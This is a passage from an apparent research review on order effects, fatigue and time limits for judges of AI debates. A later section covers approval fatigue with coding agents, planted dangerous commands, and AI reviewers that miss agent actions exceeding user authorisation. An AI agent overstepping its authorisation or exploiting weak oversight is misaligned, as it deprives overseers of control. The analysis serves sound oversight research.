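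A person who judges the same debate twice already knows both arguments the second time. They may also repeat their earlier verdict from memory or to seem consistent, which would make order look less important than it is. Waiting a few weeks reduces this problem but may not remove it. A model judge can begin the second reading in a fresh session, so this procedure suits models much better than people.

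Researchers cannot reverse a sequential debate by swapping its texts, so they have to rerun it. The debaters then write new arguments, and some verdicts would change even if the speaking order stayed the same. Researchers can measure this by also rerunning some debates in the original order. If 20% of verdicts change in the original order and 30% change in the reversed order, the reversal accounts for about 10 percentage points. This difference still combines position bias with last-mover advantage.

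### Splitting a score into content and order

If a judge gives a score and not just a winner, two readings are enough to separate the effect of the content from that of the order. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, sets out the algebra. Suppose a positive score favours whichever text comes first and a negative score favours the second. Then:

content part = ½ × (score with the right side first − score with the right side second)

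order part = ½ × (score with the right side first + score with the right side second)

A judge can see that the right side is better and still pick whichever text comes first. Suppose positive scores favor the first text, and a judge gives +5 when the right side comes first and +1 when it comes second. The content part of the score is ½ × (5 − 1) = 2 in favor of the right side, and the order part is ½ × (5 + 1) = 3 in favor of the first text. The order part is larger, so the first text wins both times, as if the judge had ignored the arguments. Averaging the right side's scores over the two orders removes the order part, and the right side wins.

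Kirin uses this algebra to correct an earlier mistake. The April 2026 version of the paper described a small evaluator that read a language model's internal states and predicted which of two replies a person had preferred. It reported an accuracy of 95.2%, but the test had always shown the preferred reply first. In a rerun on 8,552 pairs, the evaluator scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. In 75.8% of pairs, it chose the first reply in both orders. The content part alone was 64.7% accurate.

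Kirin had checked for order effects in the first version by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The scores in the two orders moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94, which showed that they responded to content. The correlation could not reveal a constant bonus for the first reply, because adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. Such a bonus had inflated the accuracy.

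The evaluator learned this preference even though its training examples presented the texts in random order. The preference was strongest after the second of five passes through the training data and had disappeared by the fourth. This matters for debate because Irving and colleagues want a trained model to stand in for the human judge. Randomising the order of the texts in training should keep such a model from developing a lasting preference for one position, but developers would still need to test the finished model with the texts swapped.

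Scores also make a second reading more useful. With the order drawn at random, Kirin's evaluator would have been right 57.1% of the time at the stage when its preference was strongest. Averaging its scores over both orders raised that to 64.7%. If a judge names only a winner, two conflicting verdicts make a tie, because there is no way to tell which preference was stronger. This is a reason to ask human judges how strongly they favour a side, although two people may use the same scale differently.

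### What balancing leaves behind

Suppose 40% of a judge's verdicts go to whichever side comes first. The judge decides the other 60% on their content and gets 80% of those right. The judge's accuracy is then:

correct side first: 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.88

correct side second: 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48

average over both orders: 0.68

This judge would look excellent in a test that always put the correct side first, and worse than chance in one that always put it second. Counterbalancing gives the fair figure of 68%. It also stops the judge's preference for the first side from favouring one kind of answer. It does not remove the noise, however, because 40% of the verdicts still have nothing to do with the arguments.

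To find the unreliable verdicts, the researcher has to have each case judged in both orders and keep only the verdicts that stay the same. In this example, that leaves 60% of cases, with an accuracy of 80%. If the rest are decided by coin flip, overall accuracy is still 68%, but the researcher now knows which cases need more work. If a more careful judge got 70% of those cases right, overall accuracy would rise to 0.48 + 0.28 = 76%.

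Kirin's figures allow the same calculation with real data. The evaluator was right in both orders on about 19% of pairs and wrong in both on about 5%. Keeping only the consistent verdicts would give an accuracy of roughly 79%, but would cover only 24% of the pairs. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a model asked to pick the best image for a prompt. In one version of the test, its choices beat a random pick by 0.047 on the study's measure of quality. On the 46% of prompts where it made the same choice in every order, the margin was 0.123.

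Cases where the judge gives the same verdict in both orders are probably easier than average, because position matters more when the arguments leave the judge unsure. An accuracy of 80% on those cases doesn't show how accurate the judge would be on the others. An overseer who discarded the inconsistent verdicts would be left with the questions that least needed debate.

With human judges, the two verdicts usually have to come from different people. If both judges have the habits in the example and their errors are independent, they are both right in 0.88 × 0.48 = 42% of cases and both wrong in 0.12 × 0.52 = 6%. They agree in 48% of cases and are right in 87% of those. The 87% would be lower on questions that mislead most people, because the judges would tend to make the same mistakes.

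### How often position decides the verdict

For some model judges, it is realistic for position to decide 40% of items. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and others in which language models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, paper or film. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. In 27 runs that recorded positions, position decided a median of 40% of items, with a range from 8% to 84%. The judges were models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and it is easier to choose carelessly between descriptions than to judge a debate carelessly.

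Judges differed in which position they favored. One chose the first description 92% of the time in one run, while another chose the second 89% of the time. The preference could also change between runs. When GPT-3.5 judged the same set of film descriptions twice on one day, it chose the first description in 11% of trials in one run and 49% in the other. Measuring a judge's position bias once and correcting for it afterwards would therefore not have worked here.

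Every pair appeared in both orders, so position could not favour the human or the model writer overall, but it did make preferences look weaker. Llama 3.1 chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time, and 83% of the time when counting only the items where it made the same choice in both orders. Counterbalanced results can therefore make a judge look indifferent when it has a clear preference on the items where its choice depends on content.

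Subtracting a fixed amount from the first side's score is an easier correction, but it works only if going first helps every advisor equally. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) tested this with model judges comparing AI systems. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. This advantage varied between systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and reached 25 points for one system. Subtracting the average would have left that system with an undeserved advantage of about 16 points whenever it came first.

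A researcher can instead record the position of each text, include it in the statistical model, and estimate its effect separately for each judge. *OSCAR* (2026) takes this approach and shows that ignoring position makes a judge look less able to recognise quality than it is. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, its estimated sensitivity to quality can fall to about 36% of the true value. In one set of chatbot comparisons, adjusting for position moved GPT-4 above an early version of Claude, which matched the ranking from human votes. The method makes better use of existing verdicts, but it cannot separate position from quality if one side always came first.

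Besides the two arguments, a debate may also present the answers, their labels (such as A and B) and the judging criteria in a particular order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) changed the order in which model judges read the criteria for scoring a text, and the scores depended on that order in 58 of 60 tests. Swapping the two arguments would not reveal this effect, so a careful design varies each order separately.

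### When the correct answer always comes first

The mistake that Kirin corrected is easy to make because many datasets store the correct answer in the first column. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions from nine sources, with and without help from an AI model. For questions from one source, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA Diamond, the correct answer always appeared as Option 1. The researchers disclose this and think it probably didn't change their results much.

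Their data can't test that, because the correct answer was always listed first in questions from this source. The error could be large. If people guessed on 20% of the questions and always chose the first of four options, every guess would be correct. With the options shuffled, only a quarter would be, so the fixed order would add 15 percentage points to their accuracy. Individual participants answered only 38.3% of these questions correctly without help, so they could have been guessing on many of them.

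Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also saw what looks like a primacy effect in people using AI advice. In one condition, participants read the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was correct. However, a model asked for its two most likely answers will probably put the more likely one first, so participants may have been responding to which answer the model rated more likely, not to the order. Shuffling the answers would have separated these two explanations.

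A fixed order does more harm in training than in testing, because the verdicts become rewards. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) warns that a judge whose accuracy collapses when the order changes gives a spurious reward signal. It measures position bias mainly by the difference in accuracy between the original and reversed orders. In the worked example, that difference is 88 − 48 = 40 points, which is the share of verdicts decided by position. A difference of zero is less informative, because a judge who picks the first side because of its position in 20% of cases, and the second in another 20%, would also score zero.

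### How many judgments it takes to see a tilt

Suppose judges choose the first speaker 55% of the time when the correct answer is equally likely to be in either position. To have an 80% chance of detecting this tilt at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs:

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 780 independent judgments

Knowing the correct answers makes the tilt easier to detect if the judges are usually right. The same tilt produces a 10-point gap in accuracy between the two positions of the correct answer. When average accuracy is 88%, as it was for Khan and colleagues' human judges, detecting that gap takes about 330 judgments. Their study had roughly 240 for each format.

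*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) illustrates the problem with small samples. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the answer shown first won 21 of 29 questions, which is statistically significant. With GPT-4.1-mini, it won 17 of 29, which is not. This second result is no evidence that GPT-4.1-mini treats both positions equally, because 17 of 29 is 59%, a larger tilt than the one in the calculation. With both judges, repeated judgments of the same question showed significant position effects on 24 of the 29 questions. Effects that favor different positions on different questions can therefore cancel out and leave an overall result near 50%.

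Repeated judgments do not count as independent ones when the aim is to draw conclusions about debates in general. Their value depends on how similar the judgments of one question tend to be:

judgments needed = 780 × (1 + (judgments per question − 1) × correlation)

With 20 judgments per question and a correlation of 0.1, the researcher needs about 2,260 judgments across 113 questions. The increase can be larger in practice. In Żatuchin's reanalysis, results for different pairings of judge and writer varied about four times as much as independent verdicts would have. The same factor would raise the required number of judgments from 780 to more than 3,000.

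Showing the same model judge each debate in both orders requires far fewer cases, because the content of each debate stays fixed. If the judge decides 90% of debates on content and gives the other 10% to the first speaker in both orders, the first speaker again wins 55% of all verdicts. Around 80 debates, each judged twice, would usually be enough to detect this bias if the judge is otherwise perfectly consistent. This method doesn't work with human judges, because they remember the first reading.

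### What hiding the order prevents

A debater that knows whether the judge will read its text first or last can write for that place in the order. If first, it can open by describing the question in terms that suit its answer, and if last, it can concentrate on leaving a strong final impression. A model that knows the order during training could learn separate tricks for each place. None of the debate experiments described earlier compared debaters that knew the order with debaters that did not, so it is unknown how much knowing it helps a debater.

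To keep debaters in a simultaneous debate from tailoring their arguments to their position, the software can randomly choose the order of presentation only after both sides have finished the round. It has to choose again each round, or the debaters will learn their positions from the first round's transcript. A debater can still use a technique that works in either position, or one that works only if that debater happens to come first. Randomizing the order also doesn't remove the judge's position bias.

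Hiding the order is impossible in a sequential debate because the second speaker has the opponent's new text to answer. Drawing the order in secret or using neutral labels does not remove the last-mover advantage. A coin toss gives both sides the same chance of speaking last, but one side still has that advantage in every debate.

### What hiding the advisors' identities prevents

Hiding the advisors' identities stops their reputations from influencing the verdict. The judge can't favour a familiar company's product, or trust a system because it won the previous debate. For this to work, the labels must change from one debate to the next, because if the same system is always "Advisor A", the judge can form an opinion of it without knowing which company made it.

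An advisor's writing may identify it even when its name is hidden. *CSR Advisory Council Update* (Byrnes, 2019) gives early results from an experiment at the Center for Scientific Review, which runs most grant reviews for the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers scored 1,200 applications in full and with identifying details removed. Over 20% of reviewers still identified the applicant correctly. A judge who reads dozens of debates between the same two systems might similarly learn to recognise their styles. Rewriting both sides in a common style might prevent this, but it could change the arguments.

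Recognising an author may affect model judges less than one would expect. Żatuchin tested whether models preferred their own descriptions more than the writing's quality and each judge's general tastes would predict. The average preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so an effect much above 4 points is unlikely. The judges chose between descriptions written by a model and by a person, not between two models arguing against each other.

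Neutral labels do not remove position bias either. *When the Judge Acts* replaced the letters on the images with two-character codes that had no natural order. The model still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected if its choices had been spread evenly, so it was favoring the position rather than the letter A. The detective debates left this question open for human judges, so it would be worth making the same change with them.

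### Reversing the case order for a second judge

Researchers can also counterbalance the order of cases. If two judges decide the same debates in opposite orders, the debates one judge reaches last are the ones the other reaches first, so no debate depends entirely on tired judges. Breast screening in England provided a very large test of this idea.

Two specialists, called readers, check each mammogram for signs of cancer, usually in batches. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 37,724 batches at 46 screening centres, half to be read in the same order by both readers and half in opposite orders. The researchers expected attention to fade during a batch. If it did, reversing one reader's order should have ensured that at least one reader was fresh, or nearly so, for each woman's images, and the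 readers should have caught more cancers.

Having the two readers view the mammograms in opposite orders made no detectable difference to how many cancers they found. They found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points, so the result rules out a benefit of that size. The readers also disagreed about equally often in both groups.

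Second readers at many centres could look up the first reader's decision, which might have masked a benefit, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where the system hid it. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their images read as planned, which would have diluted any effect only slightly.

The most likely explanation is that the readers' ability to find cancer did not fade. A reader was about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case as in the first, but the share of women the reader called back for more tests fell from 6.4% at the first case to 4.6% at the 40th. Raising fewer false alarms without missing more cancers looks more like settling on a standard than like fatigue. Reversing the order would spread the extra false alarms more evenly over the batch.

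The trial is weaker evidence about an untrained person who judges debates for two hours, because a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes and the readers were experienced professionals. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no benefit in batches read later in the day either, but they did not record how many breaks the readers took.

Having a second reader seems to matter far more than the order in which that reader sees the cases. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers found another 82 but also caused 612 more women to be recalled. A screening service can act on either reader's suspicion, whereas two debate judges who disagree have to settle on one answer, so the gain would not carry over directly. Still, if an overseer already pays for two judges, giving them different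 case orders costs almost nothing and lets researchers compare early and late verdicts on the same debates.

### Random discussion order at funders

Until 2009, panels at the Center for Scientific Review discussed grant applications in random order. They then switched to starting with the applications that had the best preliminary scores. The Scientist described the switch at the time as one of several changes meant to save time. According to Byrnes, who directs the center, it was also supposed to help reviewers compare applications of similar quality and adjust their scores as they went.

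The centre returned to random order in 2019. Reviewers had complained that interest dropped once the panel had dealt with the top applications, and Byrnes reports a significant decline in engagement as meetings went on. Applications whose assigned reviewers scored generously had also come up earlier. An application with preliminary scores of 1, 1 and 2 (where 1 is best) might come up at 8:45, and a stronger one with scores of 2, 2 and 3 not until 10:15. The panel was meant to correct such differences during the meeting, but it rarely considered the two applications together.

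The discussion order also revealed roughly how well each application had scored before the panel met. In one case, a reviewer with a conflict of interest learned of a poor score this way and confronted another reviewer. In another, an applicant withdrew before the meeting. Debate software could leak information in the same way if it put the underlying model's more probable answer first. The judge might notice the pattern and choose by position instead of by the arguments.

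The advisory council minutes published by the Center for Scientific Review (2019) state that random order "will enhance integrity, fairness, and reviewer engagement". Neither the minutes nor Byrnes's presentation gives figures on whether scores became more accurate or depended less on position. Byrnes warns that randomisation alone will not solve these problems. It makes strong and weak applications equally likely to be reviewed late in the meeting, when reviewers are tired, but some applications must still be reviewed then.

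Other funders have shown interest in random order but have little evidence about it. HRA's *Listserv Responses* (2023) records that Mara Lennard Richard of the Lupus Research Alliance, which was considering random order for a grant panel after bias training had recommended it, asked whether any other organisation had tried it and what had gone wrong. A funder that adopts random order could answer part of that question from its own records. Strong applications would no longer cluster at the start, so a steady change in scores over a meeting would suggest that the reviewers had changed how they scored.

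## Time-boxing, breaks and limits on workload

Time-boxing means that an overseer fixes how long a judge spends on an argument, a case or a session. It might reduce the judge's fatigue, which a random case order does not do. These limits address different problems, and a tight limit on each case could make the judge rely more on whichever side spoke first.

### What each kind of limit can fix

Giving each side equal time should stop a judge from studying one argument and skimming the other. This works only if the texts are about the same length, so the debaters need a word limit too. Equal attention removes one possible cause of primacy but does not reduce the recency effect that the belief-adjustment model predicts.

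A minimum time per case stops the judge from clicking straight through by keeping the page open, as Liu and colleagues' timers did, but it can't make the judge read. A maximum keeps one hard case from using up the time meant for the others. Neither does much about fatigue, which calls for a cap on the session or a break in the middle of it.

A time limit can distort verdicts even if the judge has no psychological bias. Suppose debaters A and B each write three 200-word texts, with B going last. A judge who reads 240 words a minute needs five minutes to read all 1,200 words. If the software stops the judge after four minutes, the judge misses the last 40 words of A's closing text and all of B's. That is a fifteenth of A's case and a third of B's.

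Debaters could also learn to exploit the time limit. Pietsch and Messier (2017), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, describe interviews showing that companies under audit knew they could influence their auditors by setting earlier deadlines or delaying evidence. An opening debater could similarly write dense prose that uses up the judge's time before the reply. A separate time allowance for each text would prevent this, which is probably the best reason for giving the sides equal time.

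### Time pressure and first impressions

In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) proposed that people in a hurry settle on an early judgement and stop noticing alternatives. They expected people who feared being evaluated to do this less. They tested the idea in three experiments on primacy, ethnic stereotyping and numerical anchoring, with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers.

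In the primacy experiment, participants formed an impression of another person, some under time pressure and some expecting to have to account for their judgement. Primacy increased with time pressure and decreased with accountability, according to Kruglanski's summary in *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness* (2004). The summary doesn't give the size of either effect, so an overseer can't use it to estimate how many debate verdicts a four-minute limit would change.

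The same group repeated the finding in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen, 1985), which reported three more experiments. All three confirmed the group's predictions. One used time pressure. In the other two, some participants gave a single overall judgement of a person while others judged the person on several dimensions, and primacy was stronger with the single judgement. A debate judge who only has to say who won also gives a single overall judgement, so asking for separate ratings of each side's evidence and rebuttals, after the judge has read everything, might weaken primacy.

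Tests by other researchers raise doubts about how strong primacy is. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality* lists three replications of Solomon Asch's 1946 experiments, where research on this effect began, and records two as mixed and one as failed. The failed one tested whether warmth matters more than other traits, so it is not evidence about order. Sullivan's 2018 replication, one of the mixed ones, found a small primacy effect. In *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception*, 1,395 people judged videotaped behaviour by 200 others in ten situations, and the preregistered analyses found no primacy effect. Time pressure might still produce primacy where unhurried people show none, but testing this would need a new experiment, preferably by a different group.

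Time pressure does not strengthen every mental shortcut. People tend to believe a statement more when they have seen it before. In the three experiments reported in *Judging fast and slow* (Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann, 2021), time pressure did not increase this tendency, although the researchers had expected it to. So a hurried judge is not necessarily more vulnerable to a debater who repeats the same claim in every round.

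Some pressure may even help. Pietsch and Messier describe a common theory in which decisions improve as pressure rises from low to moderate and get worse when it becomes high. They cite a 1997 experiment by Glover in which auditors under time pressure were less distracted by irrelevant information. In a 2000 experiment by Braun, however, auditors under pressure concentrated on counting misstatements and paid less attention to signs of fraud. A debate judge in a hurry might follow the main argument but miss a misleading quotation.

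The accounting research also doesn't show which side a hurried debate judge would favour. Accountants and investors mostly show recency, and when Pietsch and Messier wrote, nobody in the field had tested order effects under different levels of time pressure. If a judge favours the side that speaks last, time pressure that strengthens primacy might partly offset this. An overseer couldn't rely on that offset without measuring both effects on the same kind of debate.

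Kruglanski reports that people under time pressure tend to be more confident, and suggests that this is because they think of fewer alternatives. An overseer who gives extra weight to confident verdicts could therefore be favoring hurried ones.

### Does accountability help a tired judge?

Fatigue may have the same effect as a deadline. *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired* (Webster, Richter and Kruglanski, 1996) compared people who had just sat a long university exam with people who were not fatigued. The tired group showed more primacy, but the difference disappeared when people had to account for their impressions. This is the most direct evidence that fatigue can strengthen an order effect. It is limited because an exam brings stress and relief as well as tiredness, and because participants formed impressions of a person rather than choosing between two arguments.

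The result fits the motivational theories of fatigue that Inzlicht describes. It also suggests an easy measure, which is to tell judges before they start that someone will check some of their verdicts. The check should assess whether the verdict was right, because judges who can guess which answer the overseer prefers may choose that one.

Accountability may not protect judges from every bias or from a tight time limit. Carbone's mock jurors reinterpreted the evidence to fit their verdicts even when they had to justify their decisions. Kruglanski and Freund predicted that time pressure would matter more among people who feared evaluation. This could be because people with nothing at stake settle early anyway, so a deadline changes little for them. If so, an overseer who makes judges accountable should also give them enough time to decide carefully.

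### How much a break could be worth

None of the court, clinic and screening studies described earlier randomly assigned breaks or session lengths, so they provide no experimental estimate of how often a debate judge should rest. The Scottish and Swedish studies of nurses also had conflicting results on whether time since a break matters. The difference between quick hearings and long trials in Arkansas is too uncertain to show whether to limit a debate judge's workload by cases or by hours.

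The value of a break depends on how fast accuracy falls without one. If it falls by the same amount with each debate and a break restores it fully, then:

average loss = ½ × loss per debate × (debates between breaks − 1)

If accuracy falls by one percentage point with each debate, the average loss over ten debates in a row is 4.5 points. A break after the fifth debate reduces the average loss to 2 points, a gain of 2.5 points. If accuracy doesn't fall at all, a 15-minute break only uses up time in which the judge could have decided another debate.

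### Why a high approval rate does not show fatigue

People who work with AI coding agents already make long runs of oversight decisions. These agents write software and run commands on the user's computer, and many ask for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate was 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

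A careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same approval rate. If 3% of prompts deserve refusal, a reviewer who refuses exactly those approves 97%. One who refuses 3% of prompts at random also approves 97%, but catches only 3% of the bad ones. Distinguishing the two requires a test with known bad commands.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI handed such approvals to a separate AI model, which cannot get bored or tired over a day. The model approved 99.1% of requests, more than Claude Code's users did. OpenAI measured this rate on requests that users had approved, which may have raised it a little. The same model refused 90.3% of requests in a set of artificial cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, so its approval rate was high in the first set because nearly all of those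 requests were acceptable.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. The difference may also arise because a plan contains more to disagree with, or because people reject one just to ask for a small change.

### A test with planted commands

Anthropic also measured how often people refuse dangerous commands, which an approval rate doesn't show. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use the coding agent in a test environment. Once per session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated classifier that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands.

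Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the difference is between groups of people and does not necessarily show that individuals became less careful. Unless the command's timing was random, the late group could have contained more careless people from the start, because testers who clicked quickly may have got through more prompts. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which probably lowered the catch rate throughout.

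Even if the whole decline is real, a session cap would recover little of what the testers missed. If every dangerous command had appeared early, they would have caught about 17% instead of 13.6%. Testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so rest alone would not have solved the problem.

### Habituation and depletion

The decline could come from habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. With each click on "approve", the user learns that prompts are nearly always harmless. Depletion is a less likely cause, because clicking takes so little effort that 50 clicks should not deplete anyone much.

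Habituation and depletion call for different remedies. A habituated user should become alert again, even without rest, when a prompt looks different or a refusal turns out to matter. A depleted user should need rest and should also do worse on unrelated work. A researcher could test this by giving some users a break after 50 prompts and others a new type of prompt, then planting a dangerous command among the prompts that both groups see next.

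Debate judges should habituate less to the verdict, because they have to choose a side each time and the correct side often changes. They could still habituate to parts of a debate. If the first 30 quotations they check are all genuine, they may stop checking, and a dishonest debater then needs only one false quotation to mislead them.

### Giving people fewer decisions

The coding companies mainly responded by reducing the number of decisions rather than scheduling them better. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area where they needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under the old system. Under the new system, a reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of the 7 and asked the user about the other 3.

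Too many prompts also lead people to abandon review. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command that began with the word "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. Cutting the number of prompts may therefore preserve some human review. Users who see only doubtful requests also have less reason to assume that the next one is harmless.

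The drawback is that nobody checks the requests the model wrongly approves. The model wrongly approved about one in ten of OpenAI's artificial cases of overstepping. In an earlier test on real cases, Anthropic found that its classifier missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the 95% interval is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

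An overseer could divide debates in a similar way. Suppose a model judges 1,000 simultaneous debates in both orders and gives the same verdict both times in 800. People then judge the other 200, plus 40 drawn at random from the 800, so they give 240 verdicts instead of 1,000. Without the random sample, they would never see the model's consistent mistakes. If 10% of the model's consistent verdicts are wrong, the sample should contain about four errors, and finding exactly four would give a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 23% for the error rate. That is imprecise, but it would be enough to expose a model that was wrong a third of the time.

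### A session plan for one judge

One person judging debates of about 1,200 words, with quotations to check, would need just over two hours for one practice debate, ten real ones and a break.

| Part of the plan | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | One debate with feedback, 10 minutes | Prudence, so that early learning does not hide later fatigue |
| Number of debates | Ten, in two blocks of five | Prudence; Rahman and colleagues' participants averaged 8.8 |
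| Time for each debate | About 10 minutes, with a minimum of 5 and no forced cut-off | Experiments on time pressure and primacy support avoiding a tight limit; the exact times are prudence |
| Break | 15 minutes after the fifth debate | Mixed observational evidence; the length is prudence |
| Case order | Shuffled separately for each judge | Sound experimental design, which separates drift from difficulty |
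| Known-answer debates | Two among the first four and two among the last four | Sound experimental design; the number is prudence |
| Accountability | The judge knows in advance that someone will check some verdicts | Experiments on impressions of people, not on debates |

At 240 words a minute, reading takes five of the ten minutes, which leaves five for checking quotations and deciding. A judge who is still undecided after 15 minutes can set the debate aside for another day. The software should record each postponement, because a tired judge may start putting off the hard cases.

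The known-answer debates must look like the others, and the judge should get no feedback on them until the session ends. The overseer should randomize which of them come early and which come late. In each pair, the correct side should speak first once and second once. The overseer can then see whether accuracy falls during the session and, with data from many sessions, whether the accuracy gap between the two speaking positions widens.

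Repeating a debate within the session is a less useful check because the judge will remember it. It also measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake twice.

The software can also record how long each verdict takes, but a change in speed is hard to interpret. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Job Interviews, Earlier in the Day May Be Better* describes research by Frieder and colleagues, who expected interviewers to decide faster on later applicants because they would rely on rules of thumb. A debate judge who speeds up may also be relying on rules of thumb, or may have learned where to look. The judge's accuracy on the known-answer debates can help tell which.

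An overseer needs many sessions to detect a modest decline in one judge's accuracy. After ten sessions, the overseer has 20 early and 20 late verdicts with known answers. For a judge who is right about 80% of the time, the difference between early and late accuracy then has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, the overseer needs about 290 early and 290 late verdicts, or 145 sessions pooled across judges. More are needed if every session uses the same few debates as the test.

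With more sessions, an overseer could also test whether the break helps by leaving it out of a random half of them and comparing accuracy on the known-answer debates late in each session. Detecting a difference of the same size would take about 290 sessions in total.
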